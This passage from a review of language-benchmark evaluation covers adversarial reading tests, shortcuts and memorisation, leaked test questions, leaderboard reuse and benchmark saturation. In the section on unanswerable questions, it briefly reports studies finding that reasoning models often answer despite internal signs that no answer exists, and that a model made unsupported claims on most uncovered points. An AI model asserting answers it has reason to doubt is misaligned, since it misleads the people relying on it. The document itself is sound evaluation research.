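People also did worse with the added sentences, falling from 92.6% to 79.5% F1 on AddSent. Jia and Liang attribute much of this drop to ordinary mistakes, which count for more because AddSent keeps the worst result from up to five versions of a question. If five groups of readers answered independently, and each had a 7% chance of getting the question wrong whatever the added sentence was, the chance that at least one group got it wrong would be 1 − 0.93⁵, or about 30%. AddOneSent avoids this problem,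 and people scored 89.2% on it, a drop of 3.4 points compared with about 29 for the models.

Jia and Liang describe the models' weakness as overstability, meaning that the models failed to react to changes in wording that alter the meaning. For example, they treated "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" as if it answered a question about where Tesla moved in 1880. Image classifiers have the opposite fault, oversensitivity. A change to the pixels too slight for a person to notice can make them give a different label.

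Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, also found overstability to changes in the question. One system correctly answered "very" when asked how symmetrical the white bricks in a photograph were, and gave the same answer when asked how spherical they were. The researchers also estimated how much each word of a SQuAD question contributed to a reading model's answer. AddSent failed to fool the model 63% of the time when its added sentence lacked a noun or adjective from the question that the model relied on, and 40% of the time otherwise. This supports the idea that the models were matching a few words.

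### Whether altered texts are a fair test

The human scores show that people coped with the odd sentences without any practice. This helps answer the objection that no encyclopedia contains a sentence about the NBC division of Central Park, so failing on it is weak evidence of how a system performs in ordinary use. Mudrakarta and colleagues give a weaker reply for their own attacks. They concede that the attacks may seem unrealistic, but argue that a system that underuses important words in a question isn't safe.

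Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, replaced Wikipedia paragraphs in reading tests with later versions edited by Wikipedia's contributors, and kept only questions whose accepted answers still appeared. Sixteen fine-tuned models lost at most 1% of their F1 score on SQuAD 1.1. The small losses from these ordinary edits suggest that AddSent measures how the models handle text designed to mislead, rather than how often they fail in practice.

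Wu and colleagues then selected 234 questions on which edits had caused errors in the fine-tuned models, and tested newer models on them. The score of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, fell from 93.2% to 85.9%, and that of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, fell from 87.6% to 73.9%. But in a separate check of 210 errors on SQuAD 2.0, people could not find the correct answer in 14% of the edited paragraphs. If the edits made a similar share of the 234 questions faulty, that could explain all of GPT-4o's drop, though probably not all of Llama's.

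### Whether retraining removes the weakness

If a model fails on misleading sentences because its training data contained none, training on them should help. Jia and Liang added sentences generated by the first three steps of AddSent to SQuAD's training paragraphs and retrained BiDAF.

| Test questions | Usual training | With added sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.8% | 75.1% |
| AddSent | 34.8% | 70.4% |
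| AddSent with new fake answers, placed at the start | 34.3% | 39.2% |

The retrained model almost regained its original performance on AddSent. But when Jia and Liang used different fake answers and put the added sentence at the beginning of the paragraph, the model did almost as badly as before retraining. They concluded that it had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers.

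Min and colleagues saw a similar recovery on HotpotQA. They cut their single-paragraph model's score from 67% to 47% by choosing irrelevant paragraphs likely to mislead it. After retraining on paragraphs chosen in the same way, the model scored 60%, although it still could not combine facts from two paragraphs. It had learned new shortcuts, so the harder paragraphs had not made the questions require both facts.

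Retraining can help more when the alterations are varied. Wu and colleagues retrained fine-tuned models on thousands of real edits, and the F1 score of one of the strongest, DeBERTa, rose from 78.5% to 81.5% on the edited paragraphs of their difficult set. Training on artificial changes to letters and words also helped models handle real edits, sometimes more than training on real edits did. But the models still scored much lower on the edited paragraphs than on the originals, and some did worse on the originals after retraining. DistilBERT, the smallest model, gained four points on the edited paragraphs but lost seven on the originals.

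Models pretrained on far more text can still be distracted. *Adaptive Distraction* (2025) reports that short, coherent additions could mislead the most advanced language models of the time. In *Bactrainus* (2025), the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 scored about 80% F1 on multi-step questions when given only the relevant sentences, and 59% when given all the candidate paragraphs. The 8-billion-weight version fell from about 75% to 57%, so the larger model lost more. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) suggests instead that larger models generally handle irrelevant passages better.

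Some of these drops are hard to interpret because the researchers didn't also test people, as Jia and Liang did. In *Sieve and Sage* (2026), accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 35% to 23% when a document in the input conflicted with the right answer. A careful reader might also have trusted that document, whereas the sentences AddSent adds never contradict the right answer.

### Questions that the passage doesn't answer

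Jia and Liang built their next test, SQuAD 2.0, with Rajpurkar (*Know What You Don't Know*). It added 53,775 questions that the paragraph doesn't answer, so a model has to recognise when to leave a question blank, not just choose the phrase that fits best.

Crowdworkers wrote up to five such questions per paragraph. Each had to mention something in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940 and an unnamed 1937 treaty on whaling. It doesn't answer the question "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", but a careless reader might answer with the act.

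The team sorted 100 of the new questions by what makes them unanswerable. Another 7% turned out to be answerable after all.

| Reason | Share | Question | What the paragraph contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different name, number or date | 21% | What was the projection of sea level increases in the fourth assessment report? | The projection from the third report |
| Opposite meaning | 20% | The extinction of what led to the decline of rainforests? | An extinction that let rainforests spread |
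| Conflict with the text | 15% | What service did BSkyB give away for free unconditionally? | A service that was free only for some subscribers |
| Negation | 9% | What types of pharmacy functions have never been outsourced? | A type that some pharmacies do outsource |
| Impossible condition | 4% | After what battle did Union forces leave Jacksonville for good? | A battle after which they returned and stayed |
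| No answer implied | 24% | Who discovered Y. pestis? | A study of the disease it caused |

A model gets full marks on an unanswerable question if it leaves the answer blank and zero if it gives any answer. The tested models estimated the probability that a question had no answer and left it blank if that probability exceeded a threshold, which the researchers set using the development questions. The best model scored 66.3% F1, compared with 89.5% for people. The same design had scored 85.8% on SQuAD 1.1. A program that leaves every question blank scores 48.9%, because about half of the test questions have no answer.

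Writing these questions by hand made them harder for models. The best model scored 67.6% on them, compared with 89.6% on SQuAD questions that a program had made unanswerable by swapping names, numbers and opposites. About half of the wrong answers that models gave to unanswerable questions exactly matched the plausible answers the workers had in mind.

Scores recovered quickly, with fine-tuned BERT reaching 83.1% later in 2018. Wu and colleagues describe later fine-tuned models as superhuman on both versions of SQuAD. These models had trained on more than 43,000 unanswerable questions by the same kind of writers as the test questions, so some of the recovery may come from learning patterns that such questions share.

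Recent results suggest that the ability to decline unanswerable questions doesn't carry over automatically to current language models. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that a system should decline to answer, including those with false premises or missing details. Larger models were hardly better. Further training to reason step by step made models worse at declining, by 24% on average. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models often show internal signs that a problem has no solution, but answer anyway.

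Results depend heavily on the instructions a model is given. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) used questions the supplied material only partly answers. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, made an unsupported claim on 71% of the parts the material didn't cover. When the researchers added one sentence telling it to stay within the material, the rate fell to zero. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a careful prompt helps, but they don't think it fixes an underlying inability to reason about uncertainty. The two findings are compatible because checking whether a given text covers a point is easier than judging whether anyone knows the answer.

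### Small edits that change the answer

AddSent alters the text without changing the right answer. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) instead edited a few words in test items from ten datasets, in ways that usually changed the right answer. An item and its edited versions form a contrast set.

In one passage, a secret agent called Matt Helm has to stop the sinister Tung-Tze, "armed with spy gadgets". The question is who has the gadgets, and the answer is Helm. The edited passage reads "even though he is armed with spy gadgets", which makes the answer Tung-Tze. The two passages share almost all their words, so a model that relies on patterns in the dataset will probably give the same answer to both.

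Specialists on each dataset wrote the edits, most of which took one to three minutes. They didn't check which edits fooled a model, so that the sets wouldn't reflect one model's faults. (Other designers deliberately collect questions that a model gets wrong, which raises its own problems.) The table gives the results for the reading datasets. Its last column is the share of sets in which the model answered the original and every edited version correctly.

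| Dataset | What it tests | Original | Edited | Whole set right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Counting and arithmetic | 79.9% | 54.2% | 39.0% |
| Quoref | Who or what a phrase refers to | 70.5% | 55.4% | 29.9% |
| ROPES | Applying a passage to a new situation | 47.7% | 32.5% | 17.6% |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 38.0% | 14.0% | 8.0% |

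The last column has to be lower than the others because one mistake makes a whole set count as wrong. BoolQ has about five edits per set, so if the model's errors were independent, these scores would mean getting only about a sixth of the sets completely right. It got 59%, which means its errors were concentrated in a minority of passages.

Gardner and colleagues also checked whether the edited items were harder or had more errors than the originals. Members of the team who had not written the edits answered at least 100 items from each of four datasets. Their scores were lower on the edited items by 6.8 points for Quoref, 3 for ROPES, and about one point or less for the other two. Part of the model's 15-point drop on Quoref may therefore come from harder questions.

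The method also exposed a weakness in parsing that barely shows in the Treebank's bracket score. Gardner and colleagues edited sentences so that a phrase had to attach to a different word, such as by changing "They demanded talks with local US commanders" to "They demanded talks with great urgency." The phrase beginning with "with" describes the talks in the first sentence and the demand in the second. The parser they tested got both versions right only 17.3% of the time, although a parser of the same type scores 95.7% on the Treebank by a measure based on links between words.

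Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets can only reveal failures. A model that handles every edit in a set might still fail on an edit the set doesn't include. AddSent, SQuAD 2.0 and partial-input tests have the same limitation.

### Removing words from current models' input

By 2026 a model could also keep its score on incomplete text because it had memorised the test. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, compared this explanation with shortcuts by removing words from inference questions and testing eight large language models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived:

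*R* = 100 × (score on altered text − chance) / (score on full text − chance)

Qwen3.8-27B scored 88.9% on the full MultiNLI items, where chance is 33.3%. With the nouns removed, it kept 63% of its advantage over chance, a score of about 68%. The seven models that answered without first reasoning kept between 36% and 70% of their advantage on MultiNLI. They kept only 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose designers had asked people to write items that fooled strong models. Grok, which reasons before it answers, kept about as much on ANLI (38%) as on MultiNLI (43%).

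To rule out memorisation, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis collected 368 new items based mostly on Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote hypotheses in MultiNLI's style for some premises. For others, the models followed instructions to avoid the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions.

| What remains of the text | MultiNLI style | Without cues |
|---|---|---|
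| Everything except nouns | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Only nouns and verbs | 42–59% | 62–74% |

The figures are the range of *R* across the models. Without nouns, every model kept more of its advantage on the MultiNLI-style items, although none could have been trained on them. When only nouns and verbs remained, which removed words such as "not" and "never", the models did better on the items without cues. The second test did not include Grok. This pattern would be expected if the models used the give-away words that Gururangan and colleagues found in 2018.

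However, the models didn't need those words. Given the full text, they correctly labelled 93% to 98% of the items without cues. A high MultiNLI score can therefore come from using cues or from working out the inference, and we can't tell which from the score alone. The new set is small, and most labels were checked by only one volunteer, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also tested six models on yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark, after removing the passages containing the evidence. The models kept 64% to 89% of their advantage over guessing. A classifier that learned only from the wording of the questions did no better than always giving the most common answer, so give-away words can't explain the advantage that remained. The models had probably already learned the biomedical facts, in which case their scores are weak evidence of whether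 they used the passages.

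## New test sets, repeated use and leaked test questions

A model can also score too high because its builders adapted it, knowingly or not, to the particular questions in the test set. By 2020 teams had submitted more than a hundred systems to SQuAD's leaderboard, and everyone could see which ideas had scored well. When researchers tested systems on new questions written in the same way as the old ones, they found hardly any of the inflation that this reuse should in theory have caused. A different problem with language models trained on web text is that their training data may include the test questions.

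### How repeated use could inflate a score

Picking the best of fifty equally good versions adds a few points to a score by luck. An entrant who builds on earlier scores can gain far more. Suppose an entrant submits 100 sets of random answers to a test of 1,000 yes/no questions. About half of the sets will score slightly below 50%. The entrant reverses every answer in those sets, so that nearly all 100 now beat chance on this test, and then submits the majority answer to each question. This last entry will score about 60% without the entrant ever seeing the answer key, although it would get only 50% on new questions.

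Adaptive overfitting occurs when scores are too high because people chose models by repeatedly testing them on the same test set. Researchers do a milder version of this when they adopt a technique because it raised somebody's SQuAD score. Some of these techniques may help only on SQuAD's test questions.

New questions can expose the problem, but a score may also drop because the new questions are harder. Miller and colleagues therefore divide the difference into three parts, using a formula from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019). Written for scores instead of errors, it is:

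old score − new score = (old score − *A*) + (*A* − *B*) + (*B* − new score)

*A* is the average score the model would get on unlimited questions from the old source, and *B* is the same average for the new source.

- The adaptivity gap, old score − *A*, is the amount by which tuning to the old test questions inflated the score.
- The distribution gap, *A* − *B*, is the amount by which the new source is harder for the model.
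- The sampling gap, *B* − new score, is the luck of which new questions the researchers happened to collect.

The sampling gap is small for large test sets, about 0.6 F1 points either way in Miller's new Wikipedia set. But nobody can observe *A* or *B*, so a drop in one model's score could come from either of the other two gaps. Comparing many models helps tell these two apart, because later models had more opportunity to adapt to the old test. If adaptation were the cause, scores on new questions would level off while scores on the old ones kept rising.

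### SQuAD's procedure repeated on four kinds of text

Miller and colleagues obtained the original SQuAD code and built a new test set from 48 new articles on the same list of 10,000 Wikipedia pages, using versions from around June 2016. They built three more test sets from New York Times articles of 2015, Reddit posts of January 2016, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. Passages in all four sets matched SQuAD's in length. Crowdworkers used the same online form, instructions and time limits as SQuAD's, and received the same pay, adjusted for inflation. Each set has between 7,938 and 10,065 questions.

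The team then ran more than 100 of the programs submitted to SQuAD's leaderboard, unchanged, on the new questions. After practising on 500 training questions and checking their answers, members of the team also answered about 1,000 questions from each new set and from SQuAD's development set.

| New test set | Average drop for models (F1 points) | Drop for people (F1 points) | Slope of the fitted line |
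|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 |

The Wikipedia results test for adaptive overfitting because the source of the text stayed the same. Scores on the new questions rose with scores on the old ones and did not level off. The slope was 0.92, so better models lost slightly more. One version of BiDAF lost 0.7 points and XLNet lost 2.7. Human readers, who had scored as high as XLNet on the old questions, also lost 2.7 points, so XLNet's larger loss isn't clear evidence of mild overfitting. The readers hadn't been selected for their SQuAD scores, so the new questions were probably a little harder or had slightly worse answer keys. When the team removed faulty questions and answers by hand, the models gained 0.9 points on average.

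The development set gave a similar result, even though its answers are public and teams use it constantly. Scores on it closely matched scores on the secret test set, except for three entries that were trained directly on the development questions. The comparison can therefore detect this kind of training, but it showed no comparable effect from years of ordinary reuse.

### What the straight lines say about progress

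The models' scores on every new test set lie close to a straight line when plotted against their SQuAD scores. The slope for Amazon is 1.36, so a model that scored one point higher on SQuAD tended to score 1.36 points higher on product reviews. Progress on SQuAD therefore carried over to other kinds of text, although models did not get the same scores there as on SQuAD.

| | SQuAD | New Wikipedia | Amazon |
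|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1 | 92.4 | 92.1 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 81.7 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 85.7 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 90.8 | 80.8 |
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 76.5 | 56.2 |

A slope above 1 may mean that better models were also becoming less sensitive to the change of text, depending on how sensitivity is measured. On Amazon, BiDAF lost 21 points and XLNet-123, the stronger model, lost only 9. But BiDAF's distance from a perfect score grew by a factor of 1.9, from 22.8 to 43.8, while XLNet-123's grew by a factor of 2.8, from 5.1 to 14.3. XLNet-123 lost fewer points partly because it made fewer mistakes to begin with.

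The human scores show that the Amazon questions aren't simply much harder. Miller and colleagues also checked whether the kinds of answers, the sentence structure or the reasoning required explained the models' losses. Differences in answer types, for example, predicted a loss of two or three points on Reddit, where models lost 14. Reddit and Amazon questions more often required general knowledge to match their wording to the text, in about 20% of cases compared with 8% for SQuAD, but this explained almost none of the drop.

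More varied training data helped some models. Delphi, which was trained on six question-answering datasets including SQuAD, did better on the Reddit and Amazon test sets than any model trained only on SQuAD, and better than expected from its SQuAD score. Many other models trained on the same six datasets gained little or nothing in this way, and all of them still scored well below people.

### ImageNet's test images collected again

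Recht and colleagues had already done a similar experiment with ImageNet. They collected 10,000 new images from Flickr, uploaded at about the same time as the originals, and had crowdworkers check them with nearly the same instructions. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. The order of the models barely changed. Each one-point gain on the original test set came with an average gain of 1.1 points on the new one, so progress on the new images again did not level off. On CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark that researchers had probably tuned to even more, the corresponding gain was 1.7 points.

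Small differences in how the team selected images had a surprisingly large effect. The team built three versions of the new test set, which differed in the share of workers who, when shown an image, agreed that it belonged in its category.

| New images chosen | Average share of workers who selected each image | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original images' shares | 73% | −11.8 points |
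| From those that at least 70% selected | 85% | −3.2 points |
| From those selected most often | 93% | +2.1 points |

The researchers had checked the labels in all three sets by hand, yet average accuracy differed by 14 points between sets, about as much as it differed among the models developed after AlexNet. The original images had a share of 71%, so the new set that matched this share should have been about as hard as the original. It was harder, possibly because each share came from only about ten workers. Some doubtful images will have got a high share by luck, and the new set may have included more of them.

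In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, the researchers also show how harder images can lower every score without changing the order. Suppose each model has a skill *s*, and the images have an average difficulty *μ* with a spread of *σ*. Then

accuracy = Φ((*s* − *μ*) / √(*σ*² + 1))

where Φ is the normal curve's cumulative function, which turns 0 into 50% and 1 into 84%. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, the number inside Φ falls by the same amount for every model. A fall of 0.34 would take the best model from 82.9% to 72.9% and AlexNet from 56.5% to 43.0%, each within about a point of the measured result. Recht and colleagues offer this only as an illustration. It assumes that all models find the same images hard.

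They suggest two reasons why reuse did so little harm. Researchers may in effect follow a rule like the Ladder, an algorithm for running competitions that reveals a new score only if it clearly beats the best one so far, so that little information about the test set leaks out. The models may also be too similar for selection to exploit chance differences, since all of them learned from the same training images by similar methods. Unlike in the yes/no example, nobody submits random answers. Their results don't support one explanation over the other, and they can't exclude a form of overfitting that lowers every model's score on new test data by the same number of points.

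Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, trained five people to label images and counted any reasonable label as correct. The five were as accurate on the new images as on the old ones, while every model was less accurate on the new ones. On the 590 object categories, people beat the best model by 4% on the old images and 10% on the new ones.

### Would a different dataset have picked the same models?

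A new test set from the same source can't show whether researchers would have developed the same models without ImageNet. *ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) introduced a dataset designed to be as different from ImageNet as possible while keeping its scale of 1,000 categories with about 1,000 images each. The dataset excludes ImageNet's categories and takes its images from LAION-5B, a collection of 5 billion captioned images from the web. A program assigned each image to a category by comparing its caption with the category's dictionary definition, and no person checked the labels.

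Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine well-known designs from scratch on ImageNot, from AlexNet to recent transformers, giving each the same amount of tuning. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy was much lower on ImageNot, at about 40% to 60% compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the best design was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both.

This experiment is the closest anyone has come to rerunning the field's history with other data, and it suggests that ImageNet's careful labels were not essential for comparing designs. However, all nine designs had already succeeded, most of them on ImageNet, so we can't tell from it whether a design that researchers abandoned because of a poor ImageNet score would have done well on ImageNot. Dataset size also seems to matter. Salaudeen and Hardt note that in earlier work by Kornblith and colleagues, rankings did not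 carry over cleanly to small, older image collections.

### Do rankings replicate in reading?

Moritz Hardt, in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, concludes from such results that rankings replicate to a surprising degree but absolute scores do not. He calls rankings "the primary scientific export" of benchmarks. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that ImageNet rankings are largely the same whether you count a model's top guess, its top five, or any correct label.

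The SQuAD results mostly support Hardt. We can predict a model's Amazon score well from its SQuAD score, but only if we allow for a drop that we could not have known in advance. The ranking is less reliable near the top, where scores are close. XLNet was first on SQuAD and fifth on Amazon. On the New York Times set it lost nearly 10 points of F1 and 40 of exact match, far more than similar models, which suggests that it often found the right place but returned a few words too many or too few. The team could not explain the larger drop.

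How well SQuAD scores predict scores on another test set also depends on how that set differs from SQuAD. SQuAD scores account for 99% of the variation between models on new Wikipedia questions and 89% on questions about Amazon reviews, but only 73% on AddSent, which adds misleading sentences to the passage.

The tie between people and XLNet did not replicate. Both scored 95.1 on SQuAD, but people scored ten points higher than XLNet on Amazon. People's rank relative to models depends heavily on the text. This would be expected if rankings are stable only among entrants that learned from similar data in similar ways, since such models tend to find the same questions hard. Rankings of models against each other were therefore much better founded than the 2018 headlines that ranked machines above people.

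### Test questions in the training data

The models on SQuAD's leaderboard had all trained on the same labelled questions, and the test questions were secret. Today's language models learn from enormous collections of web pages, which differ from one company to the next and are often confidential, so an evaluator may not know whether a model's training data included the test questions.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) also includes paraphrases, translations and discussions of the questions. In adaptive overfitting, researchers learn about the test set from leaderboard scores, one number per entry, whereas contamination from a leaked file can give a model every answer.

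Researchers look for contamination in several ways:

- They search the training text for passages that also occur in the test. This requires access to the training data and can miss paraphrases.
- They examine the probabilities a model assigns to the words of a test question. If even the unusual words are oddly probable, the model may have seen the question before.
- They put a unique string of characters in the benchmark's files. A model that can reproduce the string must have trained on them.
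- They compare a model's score on the published questions with its score on reworded or newly written ones.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built Infini-gram mini, a search engine for 46 terabytes of web text, and used it to look for test items from 24 benchmarks. They cut each item into overlapping strings of 50 characters and counted it as contaminated if at least 80% of the strings occurred in a collection. By this measure, one widely used training collection contained 40.1% of the SQuAD items they checked and 18.4% of those from CoQA, the conversational reading test. The rate varied widely between collections. For SQuAD, it was 2.7% in one web crawl from early 2025 and 33.0% in another.

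For these figures, Xu and colleagues searched for each reading test's passages, not its questions. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, which many websites copy, so a match doesn't show that any question or answer leaked. Having seen a passage also helps a model less when the test supplies it, but it may still let the model answer from memory, as models probably did on BioASQ's biomedical questions.

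For tests without passages, the search looked for the questions themselves. Of the MMLU questions checked, 27.7% appeared in the same training collection. Across all the benchmarks, a language model classified 82.6% of the contaminated items in that collection as appearing with the correct answer in the same form as in the test.

### How much leaked questions change scores and rankings

Training repeatedly on leaked questions can greatly inflate a model's score. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that adding the test questions to a model's training data raised its average score on six mathematics and science benchmarks by 10.8 points.

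Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, asked whether leaks also change which model comes out ahead. They used published results on four question sets, none of them a reading test like SQuAD: MMLU, grade-school science (ARC), mathematics word problems (GSM8K) and choosing how a description continues (HellaSwag). Each question had a paraphrase that tests the same skill. A model that memorised the original should do worse on the paraphrase, so they calculated

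effect = (original − paraphrase) for the tested model − (original − paraphrase) for a clean model

They subtract the clean model's result because a paraphrase can be harder than the original question for any model. On HellaSwag, clean models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases.

Xiao and Cheng tested the measure on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. The effect was 18.7 points after ordinary training on the test questions, 6.2 points after a single pass through them, and −1.2 points for models that had seen only the legitimate training questions. The measure did not detect models trained on the paraphrases, but a comparison with newly written questions did.

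Among 47 publicly released models, the rankings on original and paraphrased questions had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved by more than three places. With newly written questions, the correlation was 0.972. In a simulation, the order changed noticeably only when leaks gave half of the models about 16 extra points on half of the questions. Effects that large were rare, though one public model, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, showed an effect of 16.4 points on GSM8K.

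These results extend Hardt's conclusion to a newer generation of models, with some reservations. The 47 models vary greatly in ability, which makes a high correlation easier to get, and a change of one place may still matter to a buyer comparing the top two. The results cover only models released by 2024, so they may not apply to later ones. Xiao and Cheng's method also can't detect the advantage a model gains from practising a type of question intensively without seeing the test itself, because such a model should do equally well on originals and paraphrases.

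### Unequal preparation for the test

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this kind of practice "training on the test task" and don't consider it cheating. Developers might include question-and-answer examples in pretraining, or choose their mix of training text by its effect on benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a direct version, in which a program ranks web documents by similarity to benchmark questions and keeps the top 10% of the text.

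In his essay, Hardt compares this to an exam taken by two students, a better one who hardly prepared and a worse one who prepared well. The exam may rank the worse student higher.

To measure the effect, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 models released before and after November 2023, when developers' reports began to mention such practices. They fitted the equation

accuracy = *α* × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN* + *r*

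*C* is the computing power used in pretraining, *c* is the point at which a model starts to beat guessing, and *r* is the score from guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the advantage of newer models over older ones that used the same computing power. This advantage was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material. For MMLU, this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K it was 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved greatly and the newer ones only a little, which eliminated the newer models' advantage. When the researchers fine-tuned only some copies of the older models, a similar gap appeared, and it disappeared again once all copies had the same training.

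The gap seems to come from newer models being better at the multiple-choice format, rather than from memorised test questions. On ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no advantage under the usual scoring, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to the text of each answer. They did have an advantage when the researchers presented the same questions as multiple choice, with lettered options.

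One proposed remedy is to fine-tune all models on the same task data before testing them. SQuAD's leaderboard came close to this unintentionally, because every entrant trained on the same questions. This may partly explain why its rankings were so stable.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried the remedy on 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They measured how well two rankings agree with Kendall's *τ*:

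*τ* = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Without fine-tuning, the average *τ* between two benchmarks was 0.52, meaning they ranked about 76% of model pairs in the same order. With fine-tuning, the average rose to 0.76, or 88% of pairs. The benchmarks included the yes/no reading test BoolQ and a version of Natural Questions that supplies no Wikipedia page. For this version of Natural Questions, agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

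*Leaderboard Incentives* treats developers as players in a game and proves that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer can gain by changing its strategy alone. Under mild conditions, tuning every model before the test creates exactly one equilibrium, in which the benchmark ranks models by their underlying quality.

But testing models after equal fine-tuning shows how good they could become at a task, while somebody who wants to use a model as it is needs to know how good it is now. If a developer has trained a model to solve mathematics problems, that skill is real, and giving every competing model the same training before comparing them hides it. Zhang and colleagues accept this and recommend reporting results both with and without equal fine-tuning.

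According to *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), a model's scores can also differ substantially depending on which set of reasoning problems it is fine-tuned on. The training questions supplied with MMLU, for instance, mostly concern reading comprehension, although MMLU itself tests general knowledge. The paper proposes a form of reinforcement learning that needs no separate training set.

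Many newer benchmarks have no training questions, and Zhang and colleagues tested only models with up to 14 billion weights. Some commercial developers also make it difficult for outsiders to fine-tune their models, so independent evaluators can't easily check whether those models are more capable or just better prepared for the test.

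## What happens when a benchmark reaches its ceiling

A benchmark stops being useful for comparing models once the best ones all score about the same, even if nobody has leaked it or tuned for it. Researchers call this saturation, and they usually respond by building a harder benchmark. Several of the best-known language benchmarks since SQuAD began this way.

A model can beat the human baseline before a benchmark is saturated. BERT passed SQuAD's human F1 score in 2018, but the test could still distinguish between good models. XLNet scored 3.3 points higher than BERT the next year, and with 9,533 questions, chance explains less than one point of that difference.

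### How to measure saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest the benchmark allows. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to that maximum, they call the benchmark stagnated, because better models may later differ in their scores. Akhtar and Reuel's 2026 slides on the paper give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, as an example of a benchmark that stagnated before models' scores separated.

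Their index compares the gap between the best score, *s₁*, and the fifth best, *s₅*, with the variation to expect from chance on a test of *n* questions:

SE = √[(*s₁*(1 − *s₁*) + *s₅*(1 − *s₅*)) / √*n*]

*R* = (*s₁* − *s₅*) / SE

index = exp(−*R*²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with chance variation. Akhtar and colleagues call values from 0.7 to 0.9 high and values above 0.9 very high. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth best 98.2%. SE is 3.4 points, so *R* is 0.30 and the index is 0.92.

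Akhtar and colleagues divided by the square root of *n* when calculating SE, whereas the usual formula divides by *n*. Their version treats MATH-500 as if it had about 22 problems. They chose it because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise have had almost no measured uncertainty. The last column of the table shows the index calculated with the usual formula.

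| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, first to fifth (points) | Published index | Index with the usual formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (regularly updated mix of tasks) | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.01 |

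The usual formula understates the uncertainty in scores because it counts only the chance involved in which questions are in the test. The wording of the prompt and mistakes in the answer key also affect scores, and adding questions doesn't remove those effects. But the published index probably overstates the uncertainty. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the usual formula, the ranking of the benchmarks changed little (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same category. Their ranking is therefore more reliable than their count of saturated benchmarks.

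The index also doesn't test the second condition, because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling. LiveBench has the highest index value in the table although its top models score only about 79%, so by the paper's definition it has stagnated.

### Which benchmarks saturate

Akhtar and colleagues calculated the index for 60 text benchmarks, including SQuAD 2.0, RACE, TriviaQA, Natural Questions and BoolQ. Most of the 60 came from reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. Saturation was high or very high in 29 of them. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, notes that it was very high in 14.

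Older benchmarks were more saturated, and several features that designers hope will protect a test made no clear difference:

- Benchmarks with secret test answers were about as saturated as public ones. Only four of the 60 were private, though, so this is weak evidence.
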